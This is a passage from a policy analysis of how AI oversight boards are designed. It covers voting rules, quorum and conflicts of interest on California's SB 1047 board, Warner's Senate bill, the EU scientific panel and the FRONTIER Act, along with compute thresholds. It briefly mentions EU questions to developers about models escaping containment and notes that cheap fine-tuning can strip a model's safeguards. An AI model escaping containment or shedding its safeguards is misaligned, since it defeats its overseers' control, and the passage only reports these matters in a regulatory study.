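The board could approve or refuse the agency's regulations and guidance, but it could not amend a draft, propose its own or order the agency to write a replacement. The bill set yearly deadlines for the agency but none for the board, so the board could have blocked a rule by never voting on it.

Whoever drafts the proposals has more influence than the board's veto suggests. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of arrangement in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). When one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, voters compare it with what they will get if they refuse, so the proposer can ask for more when that alternative is bad.

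For example, the agency might want to raise a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the nine members are ranked by the threshold each prefers, the middle member might prefer 3 × 10²⁶. Assuming members measure distance in ratios, as people who work with training compute usually do, the existing threshold is three times too low for the middle member and the agency's is about 2.7 times too high. The middle member therefore votes for the agency's draft, as do the four members who prefer higher thresholds, which gives it a majority. If the board could write the rule itself, a majority would settle on 3 × 10²⁶.

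The effect would have been stronger for the first audit rules. Because there was no earlier regulation to fall back on, members might reasonably have preferred a weak draft to none. The board could have told the agency informally what it would accept. The agency would have had reason to listen, since it had to return to the board every year, but the bill did not require it to.

Under the bill, the Governor could also have appointed an executive officer, subject to Senate confirmation, to run the board's administration. The officer would have had no vote, but someone in that role on a part-time board usually has some influence over when members receive drafts and what briefing comes with them.

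### Counting to five

The section that creates the board sets no quorum, voting threshold or tie-break rule. If a simple majority decides and all nine members vote, the Governor's five appointees can pass or block anything on their own. The four legislative appointees need at least one of those five to do either.

One way to measure a member's influence is by how often their vote would change the result. If all nine members voted by coin toss, each would be decisive whenever the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of the 256 possible combinations, or about 27% of the time. If the Governor's five always vote together, none of the other four is ever decisive.

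The Governor's appointees would all owe their seats to the Governor, who could also dismiss them, though they might not always vote together. It is easy to imagine them splitting from the Legislature's appointees, since the Governor vetoed the bill that both chambers had passed.

If the industry member withdraws from a vote because a former employer would benefit from the rule, the remaining members can split four to four. Under ordinary procedure a tied motion fails, so the agency's draft does not take effect and any earlier rule stays in force. The recusal then has the same effect as a vote against the draft, even if the member who withdrew supported it. An empty seat has this effect too, and the bill set no deadline for filling one.

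The bill has no quorum rule, which creates a larger uncertainty. Under the usual common-law rule, which the US Supreme Court applied to the Federal Trade Commission in 1967, a majority of the members makes a quorum and a majority of that quorum can act. On a board of nine, three members could therefore approve a regulation if only five attended. A court might instead have read the bill as requiring five votes, a majority of all the seats, however many members attended.

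| Who votes | Vote on the draft | If a majority of votes cast is enough | If five votes are always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Governor's five for, other four against | Approved | Approved |
| Eight, with one of the Governor's five recused | Four for, four against | Blocked | Blocked |
| Seven, with two of the Governor's five recused | Governor's three against, other four for | Approved | Blocked |
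| Five, with four absent | Three for, two against | Approved | Blocked |

If only votes cast count, a couple of recusals can give the legislative appointees control, but if five votes are always needed, every absence makes the status quo harder to change. The statute could specify in a few lines which reading applies and name alternates to vote in place of members who withdraw.

Members may also divide by background rather than by who appointed them. The three hazard specialists, for weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would then be outnumbered six to three. Suppose the weapons expert believes that a higher threshold would allow the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The reserved seat lets the expert argue this and cast one of the nine votes, but the other members don't have to defer.

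### Warner's board writes and cannot block

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) proposes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The board would develop a process for testing which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. It would also write best practices on subjects such as cybersecurity, insider threats and the funding of safety research, but it would have no vote on other bodies' rules.

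The board's evaluations could still affect who falls under the law. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on dangerous tasks, and it sets no compute threshold. Developers would have to register such a model and give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it at least 21 days before release. The board would develop the tests for what counts as a high level, but the bill does not require developers or courts to accept the results.

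The board has no fixed size. Five officials each choose at least one member: the Director of NIST, the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Director of the NSA and the Secretary of the Treasury. The Secretary of Commerce then adds people from outside government, including technical experts with and without ties to AI companies, people who build model evaluations, and anyone else whose knowledge the Secretary thinks useful. All members would need security clearances.

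This leaves the balance of the board to the Secretary. If each official picks one member and the Secretary adds six outsiders, the Secretary will have chosen seven of the eleven members, and the Director of NIST, who works under the Secretary, will have chosen an eighth. The bill doesn't specify how many of the outsiders may work for developers, so the Secretary could appoint one such person or ten.

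Members serve a term of up to three years and can serve one more. When a term ends, the board votes to fill the seat. If a seat becomes vacant for another reason, the chair nominates a replacement, from the same category where practicable, and a majority of the members must agree. Read literally, these rules also cover the government seats, so the board might vote on who replaces the NSA's choice. Letting the board choose its own members makes it harder for a new Secretary to change its direction by waiting for terms to expire, but it also lets the first majority choose people who agree with them. A new Secretary could apparently still change the board's direction by adding members, since the bill sets no maximum.

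The U.S. Senate bill covers voting in more detail than SB 1047 did. Decisions require a majority of the members present and voting, so a recusal lowers the number of votes needed and doesn't count as opposition. The bill leaves the quorum to bylaws, which the board must adopt within 120 days of enactment.

### Sixty experts and an alarm

The European Union already has an expert body for frontier models, a scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Its members took up their posts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 people and lets the Commission select them from an open call. Members can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

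The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", but it can't write or veto rules. It may issue an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or when it thinks a model belongs in the law's stricter category for systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes from its provider. An alert can also lead the Commission to move a model into the stricter category, which gives the provider extra duties.

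An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of all the panel's members (31 on a full panel), however many attend. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting against it. The panel's procedural rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. A majority would be much easier to reach if the panel could use this procedure for alerts.

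Requesting information from a developer needs less support. The member leading a task can do so with the backing of 20 of the panel's 60 members. In both cases the AI Office has two weeks to respond once the file is complete, and it can decline. It can also close an alert without taking measures, so the panel cannot make the Commission act even if all 60 members agree that a model is dangerous.

The low vote threshold for requests makes sense because answering a question is less work for a developer than undergoing an investigation, and a minority may notice something before the majority does. Under SB 1047, which had no similar provision, three worried board members could have voted against a draft, but they had no stated power to obtain a developer's records or make the agency examine a particular model.

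The panel has been useful even though it has no vote on rules. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. By 23 November the panel was planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Its 60 members can divide up that work. The Commission can appoint a lead member and two contributors for each task, and a board of nine could hardly fill those roles in five areas at once.

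### Panels for one risk at a time

The July FRONTIER Act (the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) would give its expert panels the narrower job of advising on auditors' licences. The Under Secretary would write the procedures for forming the panels. The provision doesn't specify their size, membership or voting rules, and it gives them no role in setting thresholds or the minimum contents of safety frameworks.

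The design suits the task these panels would have, which is judging auditors' plans. The Under Secretary can license an auditor only after finding every element of its plan for assessing developers adequate, and must revoke the licence if new technology makes the auditor's methods obsolete. Several biologists can judge a plan for testing biological risk better than one weapons specialist on a general board. But a panel's membership depends on the Under Secretary's own regulations, so its independence does too.

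### Reserved seats or expertise alone

Reserved seats restrict whom an official can appoint. A Governor who must name a weapons expert can't give that seat to a donor or another software executive. Reserved seats also ensure that someone on the board understands each harm the statute covers. But they limit the choice to people in the named fields, which may become less relevant. The fields in SB 1047 date from 2024. If the most serious risk in 2028 came from AI systems that conduct AI research, the bill would still require an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an expert on the new risk would have to compete for one of the open seats.

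The EU panel has partly tested this, using nationality instead of profession. Its rules require one to three members from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the fields it needs. People from these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025) objected in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus might not have an expert in such a young field. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted people with direct experience of testing frontier models, and more members in their twenties and thirties. Zenner argued that earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists who were involved in policy debates but had little contact with the technology.

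The membership list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* suggests that the quotas did less damage than Zenner feared. Every EU country has at least one member, as do Norway and Iceland. Eleven members come from countries outside the quota, one fewer than the maximum allowed. The panel also includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded research groups that test advanced models. The people Zenner asked for are on the panel, but the list can't show whether better candidates lost out.

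The effect of reserving seats depends largely on the size of the board. One member from each of 30 countries fills half of the EU's 60-person panel and leaves the other half for the strongest remaining applicants, within the national limits. California's SB 1047 reserved seven of its board's nine seats. One bad appointment to the EU panel hardly matters, because several other members know the same field. On California's board, a bad appointment to the weapons seat would have left no other member who was sure to know the subject.

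Experiments on group discussion give some support to reserved seats. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies of groups that had to pool facts that only some members knew. The groups mostly discussed facts that everyone already had. They were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all started with the full information. So having a specialist on the board doesn't guarantee that the other members will learn what the specialist knows.

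Identifying each member's expertise seems to help a group share information that only one member holds. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups of three students a murder mystery to solve. The groups discussed more of the privately held clues when everyone knew in advance which member had extra information about which suspect. A seat reserved for a weapons expert works in a similar way, because colleagues know whom to ask. However, the students were solving a puzzle with a right answer, unlike a board setting a coverage threshold. Board members may also have reasons to keep quiet that students would not.

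The evidence on people close to an industry comes from grant reviews. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how committees at the US National Institutes of Health scored research proposals. Reviewers judged quality better in their own area but were also more biased about it. The better information slightly outweighed the bias, so excluding everyone with a connection could have made funding decisions worse. Zenner takes a similar view on AI, accepting some members with industry ties as long as enough of their colleagues have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

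That result is a reason to hear from people who have built frontier models, but a weaker reason to give the industry a vote of its own. A biased grant reviewer may fund a second-rate laboratory, while a biased board member could cast the vote that blocks an audit rule for every developer in the state. The few companies subject to the rule would also have far more at stake in that vote than a laboratory has in most grants.

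Other regulators use industry knowledge while limiting the industry's votes. The law that created the PCAOB, the American overseer of company auditors, says that exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified public accountants, so the profession is always represented but never has a majority. Many advisory committees at the Food and Drug Administration include an industry representative who can speak but not vote. SB 1047 guaranteed the industry one seat and, apart from the ban on financial interests, did not limit how many of the other eight could go to people from the industry.

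The EU went further and put interest groups in a separate body. Its Advisory Forum brings together industry, civil society and academia, with permanent places for some EU agencies and standards organisations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) puts the forum's membership at 174. In November the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Forum members can argue openly for their side but have no vote on the scientific panel's alerts.

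A national board with a veto has good reason to copy this separation. Seats tied to a field of knowledge are easy to defend, and SB 1047's list needed at least one more, for someone who has run audits. Seats tied to an interest fit better in a consultative forum, or on the board without a vote, especially since any list of interests will leave someone out. California's list gave a seat to open-source developers but none to workers or consumers, whom the bill was also meant to protect.

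## Conflicts of interest and pressure on board members

SB 1047 made the industry seat on California's Board of Frontier Models hard to fill by barring every member from having a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board". It also required members to be free of outside influence and forbade them to take instructions from anyone, yet it let whoever appointed them dismiss them at any time without giving a reason.

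The California Legislature seems to have taken this wording from the 2020 ballot measure that created the state's privacy regulator. Some of it came from the EU's 2016 data protection law, which lets governments dismiss a member of a data protection authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. California kept the ban on taking instructions but allowed members to be dismissed without cause. The state's privacy law also limits whom board members may work for or represent in the first year or two after they leave. SB 1047 had no such limit, so a member could have joined a developer a week after voting on a threshold.

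### Who could lawfully take the industry seat

The bill did not define "financial interest". It's also unclear whom the board would "regulate", because it would have approved regulations but not enforced them. Developers of covered models surely count, and auditors probably do too, since they would have faced penalties for breaking rules the board had approved.

| Candidate | Eligible? | Remaining problem |
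|---|---|---|
| Current employee of a covered developer | No, because a salary is a financial interest | |
| Former employee who still owns shares or options | Not until they are gone | Shares in a private company can be hard to sell |
| Former employee who has sold everything | Yes | Old loyalties and the hope of returning |
| Employee of a developer below the threshold | Yes, while the employer stays below it | The member votes on that threshold |
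| Employee of a firm that builds products on a covered model | Probably | The employer depends on a company the board regulates |
| Investor in AI start-ups | Yes, if no holding is a covered developer | A start-up can grow into one |

A former employee with no shares is the safest choice for the board, though perhaps not immediately after leaving the company. California's general conflict-of-interest law treats $500 or more of income from a company in the previous 12 months as a financial interest. If a court had applied that definition to SB 1047, a developer's former employee would have had to wait a year after their last pay cheque before joining the board.

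An employee of a smaller developer is in a more awkward position. Suppose the employer's largest model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and cost $110 million to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the model, but a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ would. Lowering the threshold would impose new duties on the employer and, because the ban applies throughout a member's term, force the employee off the board. The state's general law would probably have required the employee's recusal from a vote on the change, but SB 1047 had no recusal rule of its own.

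The ban also had no minimum amount. Read literally, it would have excluded from all nine seats anyone whose pension fund held shares in Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. The general law exempts direct investments below $2,000 and most diversified mutual funds, and SB 1047 could have included the same exceptions in one sentence.

### Recusal, waivers and selling shares

Senator Warner's U.S. Senate bill, by contrast, requires the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to include experts affiliated with AI companies and relies on disclosure and recusal to manage their conflicts. Members would have to publicly disclose all relevant financial and employment relationships. They could not join discussions or votes from which they or their employer "would directly and materially benefit", and anyone who broke the policy would lose their seat.

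This test is hard to apply to a board that writes best practices for every developer. An employee of a developer benefits, in a sense, whenever the board recommends a cheaper practice. Affiliated experts would have to recuse themselves from almost everything if that counted as a direct benefit, and from almost nothing if it didn't. The board would write the detailed policy itself, so affiliated members would help decide what counts.

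Federal ethics rules already tend to let such people take part. A part-time member of a federal advisory committee may work on a general rule that affects their employer, as long as it has no special or distinct effect on that employer. That condition makes more sense for a rule covering thousands of hospitals than for one covering the five or so frontier developers that Khan counts, because almost any rule would affect each of those developers differently. The exemption does not cover a member's own shares.

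The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long experience with recusals. It has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts, many of which vote on whether it should approve a drug. Before each meeting, members disclose their interests and those of their spouse and dependent children. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from the audit office of Congress, explains what happens when staff find a conflict. The FDA can recuse the member or grant a waiver, on the ground either that it needs the member's expertise more than it fears the conflict, or that the interest is too small to matter.

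For the FDA's two committees that deal with opioids, GAO counted 496 invitations to 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member with shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. These low numbers suggest that a regulator can run expert committees with few waivers, although GAO did not examine how the FDA chose the members. Scarcity of experts also seems to matter, since the cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period, while nine other drug committees received none.

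An AI board would probably look more like the cancer committee. Few people have trained a frontier model, and an early employee of a leading developer may have most of their wealth in its shares. The agency could hardly call that interest small, so it would have to argue that its need for the person outweighed the conflict, and it should publish that argument. The FDA must disclose each waiver and the reasons for it at least 15 days before a meeting, but in 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it judges conflicts, and it had not replaced that guidance by March 2026.

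Members can also sell their holdings, which removes the conflict but may be expensive. Federal law lets many officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell to comply with ethics rules, but it excludes "special government employees", the category that covers most part-time advisers. Congress could extend the relief to members of an AI board. This would cost the Treasury little and widen the choice of candidates.

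Cooling-off periods can apply before or after service. An accountant can chair the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, only after at least five years out of practice. Five years is too long for AI, because someone who left a developer in late 2021 would not have worked at one since ChatGPT was released. A year would be more sensible. A limit on later jobs does more to keep votes impartial, because a member who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it. But it also puts off candidates, especially for a part-time post in a field with few employers.

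### What studies of drug votes found

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the disclosed interests of 1,379 committee members with 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If members with no ties voted for the sponsor 60% of the time, this ratio would put the figure for members with ties only to the sponsor at about 69%. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds, which would raise 60% to about 88%.

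Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. In a later talk, the same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points (reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*).

Other studies have found less evidence that conflicts affect votes. A 2006 study in the medical journal JAMA covered 221 meetings, including 76 with votes on individual products. According to an opinion article on Econlib, excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed any of the 76 results. CSPI (2024), a consumer group whose witness was an author of that study, told the FDA that the study had found a "small" relationship between certain conflicts and votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found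 a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on members' votes.

None of this research can establish that money changed anyone's vote. Companies choose their advisers, and may choose specialists who already think well of their drugs. Members with ties may also understand the drug better, as *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out, and vote differently for that reason. That project tried to separate skill from bias with a statistical model of voting, but such estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The research could also understate the effect of ties, because the FDA had already recused some members with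 serious conflicts, leaving only the votes of people it had judged fit to take part.

The size of the board affects how much a bias matters. In the coin-toss model of California's nine-member board, one member's vote is decisive about 27% of the time. Making one member 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes would raise the chance of approval by less than three points, while doing the same to four members would raise it by about ten. By this measure, a single industry seat poses a modest risk, but a group of members with similar ties poses a serious one.

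An audit rule that applies to every frontier developer raises costs for all of them, so a board member who advises three developers has three reasons to prefer a weak rule. Pham-Kanter's study does not show that such ties cancel out, because it concerned committees voting on one company's drug, where a member with ties to both the company and its competitors has interests on both sides. Ties to several AI developers are more likely to offset each other when a rule would cover one developer and spare its rival.

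### Capture and what the industry knows

Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it regulates at the public's expense. It can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. The audit "tollbooth" that Khan describes would be an example.

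For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and seven mentioned the status that industry figures enjoy among policymakers. The interviews record experts' observations and do not measure how far companies succeeded, but they suggest that much of the influence would never appear on a financial disclosure form.

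Academic funding can create conflicts of interest. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that most of those with traceable funding had received money from large technology companies. SB 1047 would have excluded a professor who owned shares in a developer from its board, but it's much less clear that it would have excluded one whose laboratory depended on a developer's grants.

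Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives on its committees who have ties to groups funded by drug companies. The open-source and safety members of an AI board could have similar ties, so the disclosure rules should cover the funders of a member's organisation as well as the member's own income.

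The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias", a conviction so strong that it may close a member's mind, as a separate problem from financial conflict. In an earlier version of *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec found that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted votes better than financial ties did. A safety researcher who expects disaster and an open-source developer who thinks the danger is imaginary could both pass any financial test. It isn't sensible to recuse people for having opinions about their own field, so boards usually appoint members with a mix of views.

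Industry's defenders reply that a board without industry people will know too little, and there is some evidence for this. In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, which kept many experts with financial ties off its advisory committees. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that votes for approval went up, the opposite of what one would expect if industry money had been driving approvals. The FDA also switched from sequential to simultaneous voting around that time, so the cap may not explain the whole change. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

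Pham-Kanter also opposes blanket exclusion, telling Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that the FDA would lose some good experts if it simply counted them. The same article quotes a critic who wants every member with a relevant tie to step aside because the public expects it. That argument has some force for an AI regulator, whose findings would be hard for outsiders to check and whose authority would depend partly on trust.

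The board can get much of this knowledge from non-voting industry representatives, like those on many FDA committees. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove these representatives where the law allowed, citing low public trust. PharmaVoice doubted that this would achieve much, since the representatives mostly supplied background on the drug. Because they don't vote, removing them deprives the committees of information without changing any votes.

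Industry testimony to a board will still be slanted. The 2026 review found that public speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA only encourages these speakers to disclose their interests, and in the opioid meetings GAO studied, 28 of 137 presentations included no disclosure statement. An AI board could require speakers to disclose their interests. It could then hear from developers' current employees as witnesses and reserve its votes for people who have left the industry and sold their shares.

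### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the main federal law on the make-up of advisory panels. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* puts the number of these panels at roughly 1,000 in early 2025. The act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in points of view and suited to its functions. It also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. It largely leaves financial conflicts to ethics law, though regulations under the act require agencies to check members' interests against that law, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* explains. The act does not protect members from dismissal.

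On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and appointed replacements. Kennedy had complained about "weak enforcement" of conflict-of-interest rules, though PharmaVoice notes reports that some estimates of conflicts at the health agencies were overblown. Such a complaint is easy to make against any expert panel, because experts usually have ties to their field.

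The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. The government argued in its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the new committee was balanced and free of inappropriate influence. On 16 March 2026, a federal judge found in a preliminary ruling that the committee was probably not fairly balanced (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) reports that only six of the committee's 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The judge suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and blocked the votes that the CDC had adopted from three of the committee's meetings.

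The order came nine months after the dismissals and did not restore the old members. The committee then had too few members to meet. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that the committee had cancelled two meetings by 6 October, when the government asked an appeals court to let Kennedy rebuild it. Some judges doubted that Murphy had properly justified suspending the appointments. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme for children covers. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said that a lot of vaccine policy was going "completely unaddressed" (IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026).

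The balance rule thus let the plaintiffs stop a lopsided committee but not get a working one. Stopping an AI board with a veto would do more damage, because the agency could not update a threshold or an audit rule until the board could vote again. The 1972 act might not cover such a board, since it applies to bodies that advise. In the vaccine case, according to the government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the parties had to address whether the committee had become too powerful to count as an advisory body. The plaintiffs replied that it was still "primarily advisory", since its recommendations needed the CDC director's approval to trigger coverage. A bill that gives a federal AI board a veto should therefore include its own balance requirement.

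Officials can bypass boards that only advise. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills complains that the FDA's commissioner has convened hand-picked "expert panels" in place of advisory committees, with too little attention to conflicts of interest. FDA officials told GAO that the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels.

### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board's membership

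The Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order from President Biden, to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members came from government and from technology and security companies. In April 2024 it published a report concluding that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The deputy chair, who worked for Microsoft's competitor Google, stood aside from that investigation. The board harshly criticized a powerful company even though it had industry members, which is some evidence that recusal can work.

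On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources and the need to prioritize national security. Members of its Cyber Safety Review Board had to stop investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The decision also covered the department's AI Safety and Security Board, set up in 2024, whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

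The review board's members had even less protection than the vaccine experts. The board had no statute of its own, and the department had exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The department also did not appoint unqualified replacements, so a court had no such appointments to suspend.

### Giving members more security

A state can protect its board members from dismissal by giving them fixed terms and allowing removal only for cause. SB 1047 limited members to eight consecutive years but set no minimum term, so a member could have been dismissed soon after being appointed. Fixed terms with removal only for cause would have made it much easier for members to vote against the Governor's wishes, and might also have helped the board survive a legal challenge. The California Supreme Court upheld the state's coastal commission in 2005 only after the Legislature had given fixed four-year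 terms to the members its leaders appointed, whom those leaders could previously remove at will.

After *Slaughter*, Congress can perhaps protect board members from removal only if their board just investigates and advises. Warner's bill offers its board little protection. It sets no minimum term, and although it requires the removal of members who break the conflict-of-interest policy, it does not rule out removal for other reasons. Its best feature is that the board itself votes on expiring seats, which gives members less reason to please the Secretary of Commerce. A single long term with no reappointment would remove that reason.

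Congress could also require notice and written reasons before a dismissal, as it does for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments. That rule has proved weak, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again.

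A better approach may be to discourage the President from emptying the board. The statute could set a strict default audit standard that applies whenever the board lacks a quorum, and bar the agency during that time from raising any coverage threshold or exempting any developer. A President who wanted lighter rules would then have to appoint a board that could approve them.

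## Updating the thresholds that decide who is covered

A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high over time. As training runs get larger, it covers more new models every year, which is a reason to raise it, but better training methods are a reason to lower it. Drafters have disagreed about who may change the threshold, how often and in which direction.

| Law or bill | Starting threshold | Who can change it | How often | Direction |
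|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | The agency and its board for compute, the Legislature for cost | Every year | Up or down |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The Legislature, on a department's advice | Advice every year | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for two tiers of large developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | Review at least every two years | Up only |
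| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | No fixed schedule | Up or down |
| Warner's bill | Dangerous capability, with no figure | An expert board designs the tests | "Periodically" | Either |

### California's yearly revision and its cost floor

SB 1047 paired each compute threshold with a cost threshold, with costs calculated at average cloud prices when training began. For a new model, the thresholds were 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Because the calculation used market prices, a developer could not report a lower cost by using its own cheap chips.

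Under the California Legislature's bill, the original developer kept some responsibility for copies that others had fine-tuned with less computing power. Read literally, though, the bill covered such a copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can cost far less, so a cheaply altered copy may have fallen outside the bill altogether.

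When it updated the two compute thresholds each year, the agency would have had to target models that posed a "significant risk" of critical harm. It would also have had to consider comparable federal thresholds, outside opinion, and the computing power used to create any "covered models" that seemed reasonably likely to cause such harm. The last factor tends to favour higher thresholds, because a dangerous model just below the threshold is not a covered model and so would not have counted as evidence under that factor. The agency could still have cited such a model as a technological development.

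The bill kept the original figures in force if the agency missed its first deadline, on 1 January 2027. It did not address later deadlines, but a regulation normally lasts until an agency replaces it, so the existing figures would have stayed in force then too.

The fixed dollar amounts limited how far the agency could widen coverage, because a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, roughly right for the leading chip of 2024. Training with 10²⁶ operations then costs about $140 million, and $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, but the $100 million cost floor would still have exempted models below 7 × 10²⁵. If the price of computing then halved, the floor would have exempted models up to 1.4 × 10²⁶, even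 though no one had decided to exempt them.

Better training methods also cut costs. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a rough example. A developer might spend $200 million on initial training and $2 million on further training. With the techniques behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, the same $2 million of further training could give equal performance after only $20 million of initial training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, far below SB 1047's floor. The agency could therefore have raised the bill's effective threshold as far as it liked but lowered it only a little.

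SB 53 kept the figure of 10²⁶ and left all changes to the Legislature. In its yearly recommendations, the Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. SB 1047 did not list any of these questions.

### The federal bill's one-way power

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but it counts all of a model's training. The House of Representatives text includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages. This has become more important since 2024 because reinforcement learning now makes up more of the training, as *Frontier AI Auditing*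 (2026) points out.

The wording is less clear for a company that adapts someone else's model. If the original training run counts towards the company's total, a start-up that spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is treated as having trained a frontier model. The size tiers start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and step up at $5 billion and $10 billion, so they would at least spare the start-up the heavier duties. The tests for both tiers include affiliated companies and apply again on the first day of each month. The definition of AI spending covers development, training, security and evaluation, but does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers.

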